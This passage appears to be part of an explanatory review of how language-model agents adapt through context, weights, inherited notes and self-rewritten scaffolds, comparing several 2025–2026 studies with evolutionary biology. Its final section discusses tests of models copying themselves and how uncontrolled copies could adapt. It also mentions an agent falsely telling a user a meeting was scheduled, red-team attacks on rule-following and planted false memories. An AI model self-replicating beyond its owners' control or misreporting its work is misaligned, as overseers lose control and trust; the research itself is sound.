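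Newer models have overtaken those results. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures how well models learn an obscure board game over ten playthroughs, with fixed weights and access to their own notes. Early models hardly improved with practice. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra in 2026, leading models have scored above the median human on average. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two.

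The game as a whole is unfamiliar, but reading rules, planning and keeping notes are familiar skills, so the improvement fits Tong and colleagues' account of combining such skills. It does not show that a large model can learn any rule from its context. Researchers cannot use the 120° threshold to decide whether it can, because nobody knows how to measure the angle between a new board game and everything a language model has read.

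## A deployed language-model agent that adapts through context, weights or both

Training shapes whether a small transformer relies more on its prompt or on its weights. Once a model is deployed as an agent, its developer can help it adapt by having the scaffold keep records of earlier tasks in the context, by training the weights further, or both. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues tested these options separately and together on Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with nine billion parameters.

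The agent worked in four environments. It fixed 22 bugs in xarray, a Python library, and did 21 chores with simulated apps, such as sorting photos and splitting bills. It carried out 22 measurements in a text-based laboratory and repaired 44 faulty queries to a financial database. Tasks in the same environment share features such as the layout of the code or the commands an app accepts, so experience with early tasks could help with later ones.

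The agent received tasks one at a time. It made 16 separate attempts at each, and its score was the share that succeeded. It learned from those attempts only after they were scored, then made at least 16 more, unscored, to gain further experience. The score therefore measures how much earlier tasks had helped with a new one. The agent learned only from its own attempts and their results, without human demonstrations or a stronger model. Mirtaheri and colleagues repeated the experiment with five different task orders.

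### Remembering attempts and training on them

To adapt through context, the scaffold placed a memory of up to about 76,000 tokens, containing transcripts of past attempts and their results, before each new task. Mirtaheri and colleagues tried keeping the best attempt from every round, even if it had failed, and keeping only successes. They tested each option with two ways of handling a full memory, either dropping the oldest transcripts or adding no new ones. Of the four combinations, keeping only successes and adding nothing once the memory was full worked best.

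To adapt through weights, they left the original weights alone and trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights. They used two training methods:

- *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that compares attempts at the same task. In the bug-fixing tasks, success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. If four of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all 16 fail, there is no difference to learn from.
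- *Self-distillation policy optimization* (SDPO) uses a second copy of the model as a teacher. The teacher sees a successful attempt at the same task or, if there is none, feedback on the failure. Training then moves the agent's word-by-word predictions towards the teacher's, so the agent learns to act as it would have with hindsight.

In the combined versions, the agent made its attempts with the memory in its context and then trained on them.

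The memory and the adapter both last through the whole stream of tasks. A new copy of Qwen3.5-9B has neither unless someone gives it the transcripts or the adapter. Until then, both count as learning within a lifetime, even though the adapter changes the weights.

### Memory helped more than weight training

The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, with standard errors across the five task orders. The versions with memory use the best memory policy.

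| | xarray | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4 ± 1.0 | 57.7 ± 0.8 | 15.6 ± 0.7 | 28.5 ± 0.7 | 28.8 ± 0.4 |
| SDPO only | 16.8 ± 0.8 | 44.8 ± 1.2 | 19.2 ± 0.6 | 27.8 ± 0.6 | 27.1 ± 0.3 |
| GRPO only | 21.8 ± 1.3 | 61.3 ± 1.3 | 31.8 ± 1.6 | 33.1 ± 1.1 | 37.0 ± 0.7 |
| Memory only | 33.4 ± 0.6 | 78.2 ± 3.4 | 53.2 ± 1.8 | 32.7 ± 1.5 | 49.4 ± 1.0 |
| Memory and SDPO | 35.2 ± 1.4 | 76.8 ± 1.5 | 50.2 ± 4.3 | 30.6 ± 0.8 | 48.2 ± 1.6 |
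| Memory and GRPO | 37.6 ± 1.4 | 74.5 ± 4.1 | 58.1 ± 1.2 | 36.3 ± 1.6 | 51.6 ± 1.3 |

Memory alone raised mean success by about 21 percentage points, compared with eight for GRPO alone. Memory more than tripled success in the laboratory but added only four points on the database, where GRPO did about as well. The database had twice as many tasks as any other environment, which may have given weight training more time to improve the agent. SDPO alone slightly lowered the mean, mainly because it did badly with the apps.

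Adding GRPO to memory gave the highest score, 51.6%, but this gain of about two points is uncertain. It ranged from −0.6 to 6.7 points across the five task orders, and Mirtaheri and colleagues picked the best combination after seeing the results. The evidence that GRPO helps in general is stronger, because it raised the mean under all four memory policies. When memory included failures and stopped growing once full, GRPO raised the mean from 43.5% to 49.8% and improved the result in every environment and task order.

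GRPO took eight training steps per task and SDPO took three, but SDPO had 50% more attempts to learn from. Because the training methods had unequal resources, the results compare complete procedures and do not show that one principle of learning is better than the other.

### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

With memory, the agent searched xarray's code less, surveyed the laboratory less and almost stopped consulting the apps' documentation. Its attempts were shorter, even the successful ones. A useful memory should have this effect, since an app's commands are the same from one task to the next.

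However, the agent ran fewer test queries on the database before submitting a repair. On the last task of one stream, it ran none in any of its 16 attempts, while the agent with no adaptation and the agent with GRPO alone always ran at least one.

In reaction-norm terms, an agent can safely use a fixed response for whatever stays the same throughout the environment, but its response to the details of each task must vary with them. An agent with memory sometimes acted as if those details were fixed too. In one attempt at splitting an electricity bill, it read that the bill was $119 and found the user's three roommates, but then asked each for $31.25 instead of $29.75, a quarter of the bill. The wrong figure is a quarter of $125, so it may have come from an earlier bill, though Mirtaheri and colleagues do not trace its source.

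Adding GRPO partly restored the checking without bringing back the unnecessary lookups. The agent more often repeated a test after editing code, read back its changes in an app, or inspected a substance while heating it. On the database, test queries became rarer at first, then recovered later in training. On the electricity bill, the agent with both memory and GRPO succeeded in all 16 attempts, while the agent with memory alone succeeded in 10.

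Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that memory encourages shortcuts, and that GRPO discourages those that fail on the current task. SDPO did not consistently restore the checks. They suspect that its teacher, which also relies on extra information in its context, may pass on the same shortcuts.

Checking has not been shown to cause the higher success. On the last database task of another stream, the agent with memory and GRPO ran a test query in every attempt but passed only twice, while the agent with memory and SDPO never ran one and passed six times. An experiment that forced or prevented checks would show more clearly whether they affect success.

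### Studies in which weight training did better

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found in *CLaaS* that training an agent's weights worked far better than adapting it through context. The agent had to follow several rules set by a developer while another model tried to make it break one. It succeeded 27.2% of the time without adaptation. Its final success rate was 24.1% with a memory of earlier attacks, and between 43.9% and 75.2% with three kinds of weight training. SDPO performed best, although it had performed worst in the study by Mirtaheri and colleagues.

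These final scores include scenarios the agent had already trained on. On scenarios it had not yet seen, SDPO reached 61.2% and memory reached 28.3%, so with SDPO the agent had learned something more general than the answers to its training scenarios.

The memory in this study held the attackers' messages and the verdicts but not the agent's own replies, so it contained no successful examples to copy. Fallah and colleagues also point out that an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while the agent must obey every rule, and each scenario combines the rules differently. Memory may be better suited to facts about an environment, and weight training to a general habit such as putting the developer's rules first, but neither study tested this directly.

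*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods across a series of staged changes and found that none was best for all of them. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, quickly improved the agent's answers to financial questions. After a further stage on biology, financial accuracy fell almost to its starting level. With one form of self-distillation, by contrast, accuracy in all three subjects ended at or above its starting level.

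When facts in Wikipedia changed from month to month, GEPA learned the most new facts but lost some unchanged ones, and GRPO did best among the methods that update weights. Self-distillation also seemed to damage unchanged facts, but this disappeared when Harrington and colleagues removed cosmetic edits from the test. GRPO did poorly on a noisier problem, predicting from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise. A single report is a weak predictor of the share price, so GRPO often reinforced answers that had been right by chance.

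The three studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Mirtaheri and colleagues | Fallah and colleagues | Harrington and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B | Mainly Qwen3-8B |
| What changes | The task, within one environment | The rules and the attacker's tactics | The subject, the facts or the year, in stages |
| What the context carries forward | Full transcripts, up to 76,000 tokens | Attacks and verdicts, up to 20,000 tokens | Rewritten instructions or a list of lessons |
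| Source of experience | At least 32 of its own attempts per task | One pass through each scenario | Usually 500 supplied examples per stage |
| What worked better | Context | Weights | Depends on the change |

A rewritten prompt can lose an old lesson as soon as a new one replaces it, whereas a memory of transcripts keeps the old ones alongside the new until it is full. This may explain why Harrington and colleagues found adapting through text less stable than Mirtaheri and colleagues did.

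### Speed, cost and capacity

A transcript can help on the next attempt, while weight training usually needs many examples. The two can also speed each other up. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) combined reinforcement learning with GEPA's prompt rewriting and matched the best result of reinforcement learning alone in as little as a third of the training steps. They also trained a model on three tasks in turn, for 200 steps each. On the second task, the model gained 2.6 percentage points with reinforcement learning alone and 21.3 with the combination. Keeping the lessons of one task in text seems to make it easier for the weights to learn the next.

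Using a text memory takes more computation than using an adapter, because the model has to process the stored text again each time. In *Engram Injection* (2026), Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues found that a question took about 3,100 tokens with a full written history in the prompt, about 150 with only the most relevant records, and six with the facts stored in an adapter. Most of the computation for an adapter happens earlier, during training.

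Weights were much worse than context at keeping track of when a fact was true. Siavoshian and colleagues tested models on 62 pairs of questions about facts that had changed. Each pair had one question about the time before the change and one about the time after it. A model that retrieved dated records got both answers right for all 62 pairs, and one given the full history did so for 59. The adapters didn't get both answers right for any pair, although in other tests they could recall most of the facts they had stored.

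However, a model sometimes recalls more from its weights than from text. In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions about users' past conversations. The model scored 59.9% after self-distillation into an adapter, compared with 51.9% when the extracted facts were in its context and 47.8% when it retrieved only some of them. The advantage depended heavily on the training method, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same data scored only 36.9%. With the adapter, the model gradually forgot older facts and sometimes invented answers to questions the user's history did not cover. Checking its answers against written records raised the score by a further 6.2 points.

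*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) explains that a full external memory can drop some records and leave the rest intact, while new training can overwrite older content in shared weights. The memory in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment often filled up. When it included transcripts of failed attempts, the agent reached the last xarray task with transcripts from only about six of the 21 earlier tasks if the scaffold dropped the oldest ones, and about three if it stopped adding new ones. Mean success on xarray was still 35.6% when the scaffold stopped adding transcripts, compared with 13.4% without memory.

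Better context management could probably improve on the 49.4% achieved with memory alone. Mirtaheri and colleagues replayed raw transcripts partly because Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, had found that this worked better than dedicated memory systems. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) has since reported better results than raw replay, using a scaffold that corrects outdated lessons.

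### When a tool changes without warning

Mirtaheri and colleagues changed the task but never the environment, so a command that worked once kept working. Their experiment therefore cannot show what happens when the environment suddenly changes. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Experience Rot* with six other models, but only for experience kept in the context or in stored files.

In one case, a calendar service renamed the field for an event's participants from "attendees" to "guests". An agent that had already used the service still wrote "attendees", although the tool description in its context showed the new name. The service accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and saved an event with no participants. The agent then told the user that it had scheduled the meeting.

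Up-to-date experience helped most when the documentation was incomplete, such as when it said that priorities run from 1 to 4 but not which is highest. With incomplete documentation, agents with up-to-date experience succeeded every time, compared with 63% of the time for agents with no experience and 23% for those with outdated experience. Outdated experience was still harmful when the documentation was complete. Agents with it succeeded less than half the time, while those with no experience succeeded at least 88% of the time. Similarly, in Paenke's simulation, inherited learning became a handicap once the environment switched. The robots with a direction sensor avoided this problem by learning to follow the sensor, but the calendar agent did not use the reliable cue it had, the complete documentation.

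Telling agents that the service had changed barely helped, but telling them to read back the saved result before finishing raised success from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation and from 46% to 91% with complete documentation. This instruction also more than doubled the number of calls to the model. GRPO made Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent more likely to read back its results, so it might also protect an agent from such changes, but this is a guess because Xu and colleagues did not test weight training.

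### What a new copy would receive

A new copy can inherit an agent's experience through its memory, its adapter or both. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested all three options on agents that had finished a stream with memory and GRPO, removing the memory, the adapter or neither. On xarray, under the policy that included failures, the complete agent solved 43.8% of the tasks, the adapter alone 32.1% and the memory alone 23.6%. On the apps, the memory alone kept most of the benefit, while the adapter alone did worse than the original model.

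Agents with both parts did best in all four environments, under both memory policies tested. But the agents had already seen these tasks, and each result comes from a single task order, so the figures measure how much a copy would retain, not how well it would handle new tasks.

They also moved the finished agents to the other environments. Memories from the apps, the laboratory and the database all improved success on xarray, but memories from other environments always reduced success with the apps. Copying an agent's memories into a different environment can therefore make the new copy less successful than if it had started with none.

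## Agents with fixed weights that pass notes and tools to their successors

Mirtaheri and colleagues examined only once what a copy would keep from a finished agent's memory and adapter. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) kept the weights fixed and followed inheritance over 20 to 40 rounds. Each new instance started with a fresh context and inherited the tools, strategies and notes that earlier instances had written. This is inheritance of acquired traits, as in the robots that inherited learned controllers, but here a person can read what the successors receive.

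### How a lineage revises what it passes on

In chess, each round includes 16 training games against Stockfish, a strong chess program with adjustable skill. The agent can read the lineage's stored artifacts during a game but cannot change them. It can also write temporary tools, which disappear when the game ends. Afterwards, Stockfish at its strongest setting rates each of the agent's moves. The same model then reads the games and ratings in a separate reflection session, where it can add, rewrite or delete artifacts. If the revised set passes an automatic check, the next round's instances inherit it. If not, the model can try again, and after six failed attempts the old set stays in place.

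Singh and colleagues also have an agent play *held-out games* with each new set of artifacts, to test whether the artifacts help beyond the training games. The reflection session never sees these games. In the harder version of chess, the training opponents range from 1 to 8 on Stockfish's skill scale of 0 to 20. Twelve of the held-out games are against opponents of similar strength (skill 3 to 8), and another 12 are against stronger ones (skill 12). A win counts as one point and a draw as half, and the score is the percentage of possible points. A game the agent fails to finish within 64 calls to the model counts as a loss, so a lineage also has to learn to finish games within that limit.

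The stronger opponents are only partly unfamiliar, because the best move in a chess position is mostly the same whoever the opponent is. A highland ragwort at the bottom of Mount Etna, by contrast, needs different leaves. These games therefore test whether an inherited response is good enough for harder conditions, and provide little evidence about conditions that call for a different response.

### Gains, stagnation and decline

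Singh and colleagues used the same loop for Go on a small board and for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. The table gives some of their results. The final chess scores are averages over several late rounds.

| Game and model | Opponents | First score | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard chess, Claude Fable 5 | Familiar | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Hard chess, Claude Opus 5 | Familiar | 25.0% | 66.4% |
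| Hard chess, GPT-5.6 Sol | Familiar | About 0% | 36.9% |
| Easy chess, Claude Opus 4.8 | Familiar | 0% | 19.0% |
| Go, Claude Fable 5 | Familiar | 20% | 80% |
| Go, Claude Fable 5 | Stronger | 0% | 50% |
| Go, Claude Opus 4.8 | Familiar | 40% | 10–25% |
| Hex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Familiar | 40% | 77.5% |
| Hex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Stronger | 28.1% | 78.1% |

The largest gains are too big to be luck. In Go, Fable 5 went from 4 to 16 wins in 20 games against familiar opponents, and from 0 to 6 wins in 12 games against stronger ones. Small differences are unreliable, because one extra win in 12 games raises the score by more than eight points and each model had only one lineage in each version of each game. Gains were generally smaller or less consistent against stronger opponents than against familiar ones, though GPT-5.6 Sol gained more against the stronger opponents in Hex.

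Several other models stayed close to their first score in chess, and a few scored lower. Opus 4.8 got worse at Go but improved substantially at Hex. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the models that learned little or slowly in these games, and they also did not improve when Epoch AI had them play its board game 30 times with their own notes.

Some of the improvement clearly came from experience. Fable 5 wrote a chess engine, a program that searches ahead for good moves. In one game the engine reached the limit of 150 moves a side, so the game scored zero. The model then changed the engine to give draws a higher value as the limit approached. Twelve rounds later, the engine held a drawn position late in a game until Stockfish made a mistake, and then won.

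But a model can write a chess engine without having played a game. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the value of experience from the value of the extra computation spent on writing tools. Comparison with a lineage that revised its artifacts for just as long without seeing any games would separate the two.

NetHack, a dungeon-exploration computer game, is a harder test because the player sees only part of the map and the map changes every game. Singh and colleagues ran six lineages for 40 rounds, with ten new games at each stage. Only Claude Opus 5.5 improved reliably, from an average score of about 2,000 in the first three sets of games to about 6,000 in the last five. Opus 5's average rose from about 1,500 to 1,900 and Claude Sonnet 5's from 680 to 800, while Opus 4.8's hardly changed. The averages fell for GPT-5.6 Sol, from about 570 to 420, and for GPT-5.6 Luna,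 from 210 to 120.

Opus 5.5 averaged 9,015 after ten rounds, but three of the ten games supplied 69% of the total. It also started well ahead of the other models, so its lead is not all due to learning. A larger inheritance did not guarantee a better score. After ten rounds, Opus 5 had three times as much tool code as Opus 5.5 but averaged only 1,919.

### Learning per dollar

Singh and colleagues define *agent plasticity* as the gain in held-out score per unit of learning cost:

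P = (S_T − S_0)/C_T

Here S_0 is the starting score, S_T is the score after T rounds, and C_T is the cost of the training games and reflection sessions up to then. They report the ratio in percentage points per $1,000. An agent that rises from 20% to 50% for $500 has a value of 60. If it spends another $500 without improving, the value drops to 30. For their main measure, they fit a smooth curve to the scores and count only the gain and cost up to 90% of the total rise, so that agents aren't penalised for continuing after they stop improving.

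This measures how efficiently a lineage improves what it passes on, which is heritable change rather than plasticity in the biological sense, despite the measure's name. The nearest biological concept is *evolvability*, a population's capacity for adaptive heritable change. An agent's plasticity would be how well it adjusts during a single game, for example by writing a temporary tool. The first score, from before the lineage has any artifacts, reflects both that ability and what is already in the weights.

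The next table gives the main measure for chess, Go and Hex combined, with both scores and costs averaged across the games.

| Model | Points gained per $1,000 | Cost of ten points at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 298 | $34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 233 | $43 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | $175 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | $714 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 (no reliable rise) | – |

Fable 5 reached the highest score but gained less than a fifth as much per dollar as Sol. Sol started below Opus 4.8 and finished above it, so neither a lineage's first score nor its last is a good guide to how cheaply it learns. The ranking partly reflects what companies charge, since halving a model's price would double its gain per dollar even if it learned no differently. The ranking also depends on the task. Sol was the most efficient learner in the board games but got worse at NetHack.

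### When inherited tools fail to help

Singh and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify each mistake in the board games, using the game records and logs of which files the agent had opened or run. Either the lineage had no artifact that addressed the problem, the agent didn't use the one it had, or the agent used it and still failed.

Some lineages mostly ignored the notes and tools they inherited. In chess, Luna used none in about 98% of the decisions where one was relevant, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used none in about 87%. The figure was only 2–6% for Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Sol. Lineages that used their notes and tools more also tended to improve more in the board games.

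Using artifacts did not ensure good play. Those four models used artifacts about equally often in chess but ended with very different scores, and 83–99% of their remaining mistakes happened while they were using a relevant one. In Go, Opus 4.8's successful artifact use, by this measure, rose from about 60% to 93% of relevant decisions, yet it won fewer games. Its artifacts may have been poor, or may have helped with moves that did not decide the game. Singh and colleagues did not test either explanation by removing or replacing artifacts.

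Agents that inherit the same artifacts can also behave differently. GPT-5.5 used its chess artifacts in almost every relevant decision from the second to the eighth round, but in only 32–50% of them after that, although the artifacts had not changed.

### Lessons that fit only the past

An inherited lesson can be a fixed answer or a rule for responding to conditions. After one bad opening move, Sol added that exact position to a list in its engine, with an instruction not to repeat the move. The entry worked when the position came up again two rounds later, but it is useless in any other. In NetHack, Opus 5.5 inherited something closer to a reaction norm. Praying heals a character only if it is in serious trouble and has not prayed recently, and Opus's control program checks both conditions before it allows a prayer. An early instance bypassed the check and died, so the lineage added a rule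 to pray only through the program. A later instance followed the rule and recovered, though others still sometimes ignored it.

Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, found that lessons often become too general. They studied *skills*, stored procedures or code that an agent loads before a task, and compared several methods of writing them from practice tasks. Of 21 finished skills that raised scores on the practice tasks, five kept the whole gain on new tasks of the same kind, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. One skill originally included an instruction to create a summary file when the task required one. A revision required the file for every task, which raised the practice score by five points and lowered the score on new tasks by five.

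Piao and colleagues then tried passing on only a guide on how to write skills. For each task, the agent uses the guide to write a new skill suited to that task's files and tools, then discards the skill. This method beat the best existing one on all six benchmarks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points. It had some unfair advantage because, unlike the others, it could check its output and retry once. Still, the result fits the earlier one from robots that inherited a response to their direction sensor.

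Skills that help an agent in conditions similar to its training tasks can hurt its performance when conditions differ more. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five methods of revising skills by giving agents with fixed weights a series of simulated trading tasks. All five methods improved results in new markets similar to the ones the agents had learned from. When the researchers changed how the agents saw the market or which opponents they faced, agents using three of the five methods did worse than an agent that had stored nothing.

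The kind of experience agents learn from matters too. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, let agents learn only from failed attempts, without telling them that they had failed. The stored lessons often helped when the agents retried the same tasks but seldom helped with new ones. Depending on the model and task, 23% to 43% of the updates that the researchers checked by hand contained advice likely to cause further failures. Even when the researchers kept only correct lessons, agents in four of five tests did no better on new tasks than they did without any lessons. Lessons from successful attempts transferred better. Singh and colleagues' chess agents learned from wins as well as losses and received an expert rating of every move, which may be one reason some of them improved so much.

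### Inheriting a mistake

Claude Opus 5 had improved substantially in Go until the last round, when a tool-making error caused its score to drop sharply. The automatic check did not catch the error because it tests whether artifacts have the right format and whether the code runs, not whether the agent plays better with them. Every instance in that round inherited the same artifacts, whereas a harmful mutation in a population of water fleas starts in one animal and the others reproduce without it. The error came too late for another reflection session to correct it, so nobody knows whether the lineage would have recovered.

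Harmful artifacts can also start as a reasonable response to a real problem. Luna often lost chess games by running out of model calls. By the last round, its notes included an instruction for later instances to save calls by playing the first move in the list of legal moves without considering others. The share of moves that were first on the list rose from below 20% to 65%, but Luna still ran out of calls in some games. In one game, playing this way gave away a knight on the third move and allowed checkmate soon after the thirteenth.

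From the fifth round on, GPT-5.5's notes and code ruled out an early capture that loses a knight for a pawn, but its engine kept playing it. The engine first looked for a move in a list of prepared openings, which still contained the capture, and played it before the code could reject it. The lineage kept adding rules against the move without removing it from the list.

Errors like these can last. *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark of agents that build up skills over many tasks, found that incorrect early skills can keep lowering later performance. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey that also calls this kind of inheritance Lamarckian, warns that later generations could inherit false memories planted by an attacker and might reinforce them. Private information about earlier users could accumulate in the same way.

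One remedy is to test each revision before passing it on. Lin and colleagues found that stricter acceptance rules cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%. However, the agents then missed a better update 16.5% of the time, which never happened under the looser rules. The stricter rules were safer mainly because they accepted fewer changes, and they did not better predict which changes would help with new tasks.

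### Competition, extinction and changing rules

Singh and colleagues' lineages did not compete. Each continued to the last round no matter how badly it played, and a high score did not give it more successors. The experiment therefore measures improvement within a lineage but not evolution by selection among lineages.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, added competition. They gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 agents that used the same model and differed only in their prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer. In one market, agents lost 500 for each wrong answer, and in the other they paid one unit for each token they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent took its place, using a randomly rewritten version of a successful agent's prompt. The agents had no memory and did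 not know the payment rules, so this inheritance was closer to Darwinian than Lamarckian.

The average income per round in the table follows from the average accuracy and token use.

| | Market that fines errors | Market that charges for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 |
| Average income per round, first to last round | −215 to +70 | −209 to −60 |
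| Founding lineages left after 25 rounds (of 20) | 5.1 | 1.3 |

Both populations adapted, but only the first began to earn more than it spent, which resembles evolutionary rescue. In the second market, an average agent in the last round would still have gone bankrupt after about 17 rounds. That population lasted only because the researchers replaced every bankrupt agent and gave its successor another 1,000 units, so, as with the robots, only individual lineages could disappear. Accuracy collapsed in the second market because prompts that led to short answers also led to wrong ones, even though nothing penalised accuracy or rewarded errors.

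The rules of these markets and games never changed. Lin and colleagues did test a change, reversing a market pattern after three learning tasks and giving the agents two more tasks to notice. The agents did not reliably revise their stored rule under any method, though two tasks may be too few to expect it.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, gave agents longer to adjust, running 20 models through series of 16 to 32 tasks in simulated applications, each with one to three unannounced changes. Every task began in a new conversation, with or without the notes and skills from earlier tasks. Inherited notes raised GPT-6.1 Sol's average score from 25 to 74, for example, but it scored only 39 on the first tasks that a change affected. After those tasks, no model had correctly recorded more than 38% of what its notes now needed to contain. Stronger models often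 completed the corrections later.

Notes may do less damage than a full record when conditions change. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with altered tools, outdated experience lowered success by 53 percentage points when the earlier task was still in the conversation, and by 20 to 30 points when a new session received only notes or skills. Agents with notes checked the documentation more often, although most of their notes recorded the old way of using the tool. When the earlier tasks stayed in the conversation, success after a change fell from 46% for agents that had done one such task to 26% for those that had done ten. If inherited notes have the same effect, agents in a lineage with a long record of success could be the slowest to notice that conditions have changed.

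## Self-copying AI agents after a sudden change in their surroundings

In the experiments so far, researchers decided which agents continued and what their successors inherited. Suppose instead that many copies of an agent are running outside any owner's control, that each can make more copies, and that a service they all depend on suddenly changes or closes. Researchers have tested parts of this hypothetical scenario separately, so predictions about the whole are inferred from those tests and from the theory of evolutionary rescue.

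### How well agents can copy themselves

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on skills they would need to copy themselves. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for five leading models from the third quarter of 2025. In controlled, simplified tests, the models did better on the early stages of the process than on the later ones.

The AI Security Institute tests each skill separately, so its results are better evidence that a model can't copy itself than that it can. A model that lacks the component skills probably can't copy itself, but one that has them all might still fail to combine them. Even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to copy itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, likewise found that AI systems did not consistently show the abilities needed to escape human control, and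 could not yet combine them reliably over long periods.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes more recent tests at Anthropic. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps of copying themselves but made mistakes when putting them together. GLM-5.2 (a larger model that anyone can download) and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. They also expected such copying to be slow, with the number of copies taking days to double.

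The researchers had removed some security steps, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) quotes the software executive Gregory Kurtzer, who objected that the researchers' own software had started the agents and that the agents had explicit instructions to spread. These are good reasons to doubt that the agents would have spread on their own or got past ordinary defences.

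*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from the same month, rated the evidence for autonomous copying as speculative. It relied on two conflicting studies from 2025, neither of which showed an agent copying itself repeatedly under realistic conditions. Anthropic's tests make the scenario more plausible, but copying in a prepared network is much easier than surviving for months while people try to remove the copies.

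### Five ways to adapt

The table lists five ways a copy could adapt to a changed service, roughly from fastest to slowest. The speeds and costs come from experiments in which researchers supplied the computers, tasks and scores, so uncontrolled copies might adapt more slowly.

| Channel | Speed | Cost | Main limits | Does a copy inherit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live context | Seconds to minutes, within a task | Processing the extra text at each step | Space, misleading cues, and what the model can work out | Only if it starts with the context of a running task |
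| Stored artifacts | From the next task | Writing them, then reading them each time | Lessons that are wrong, outdated, too general or ignored | Yes, if it can read them |
| Prompt | Minutes to hours for a revision | Many attempts, and tests of the new wording | Unclear feedback, and details lost when lessons are merged | Yes, if it starts with the new prompt |
| Scaffold | Hours for a version, days or weeks for large gains | Writing and testing code for every version | The model's programming ability, and edits that break the agent | Yes, if it receives the new code |
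| Weights | Hours to weeks | Training hardware and usually many examples | Too little data, and damage to older abilities | Yes, if it receives the new weights or adapter |

A copy could find a renamed command using only its context, and if it saved a note, later copies would not have to search for the command again. Inherited notes greatly improved some of Singh and colleagues' game-playing agents and also helped in Anthropic's tests of self-copying. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at one stage rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

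Revising a prompt is slower because one failure rarely shows which instruction was at fault. In *TextualRL*, Huai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had an agent with fixed weights attempt each task several times. A second model compared the successes with the failures and proposed changes to the instructions. If every attempt at a task had the same result, the second model looked for a pattern across several tasks. It then checked each proposal against evidence from other tasks, since an instruction to give only the answer, for example, would be wrong for tasks that allow an explanation.

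The method kept a revision only if it raised the score on a separate set of tasks. Across six benchmarks, accuracy rose by an average of 24.4 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 15.3 for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. Most of that gain came from having well-tuned instructions rather than from this particular method, which beat the best existing one by only 0.9 and 3.2 points, respectively.

After a sudden change, the final check could reject a prompt that suited the new service, because the prompt might score worse if the separate tasks dated from before the change. The copies would need new tasks and a reliable way to score them before they could tell a good revision from a bad one.

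### Scaffolds that agents rewrite and pass on

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed that agents can substantially improve the code their successors inherit. They started with one simple programming agent, which ran on a model with fixed weights. In each round, an agent read the records of its test results, chose a feature to add and wrote it into a copy of its own code. The researchers' program tested the copy and added it to an archive if it could still edit code. Any agent in the archive could become a parent, but those with high scores and few offspring had the best chance.

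After 80 rounds, the share of software problems solved on the benchmark SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. Better editing tools contributed to this gain, as did making several attempts and choosing the best. The model's weights stayed the same, so the whole gain came from heritable changes to the scaffold. The improved scaffold also helped a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5% of the test problems with it and 19% with the original.

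The archive mattered because not every change was an improvement. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents. When the researchers instead kept only the latest working version, a bad edit made later progress harder. The archive is a little like the dormant water flea eggs in the mud of Portage Lake, which preserve genotypes that may have disappeared from the water above. Uncontrolled copies might have no archive, in which case a version that failed after a change would be lost.

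In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure determined how each agent chose its next improvement. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of the code that agents could rewrite and pass on. Agents used this ability to add a lasting memory and to track which versions had performed best.

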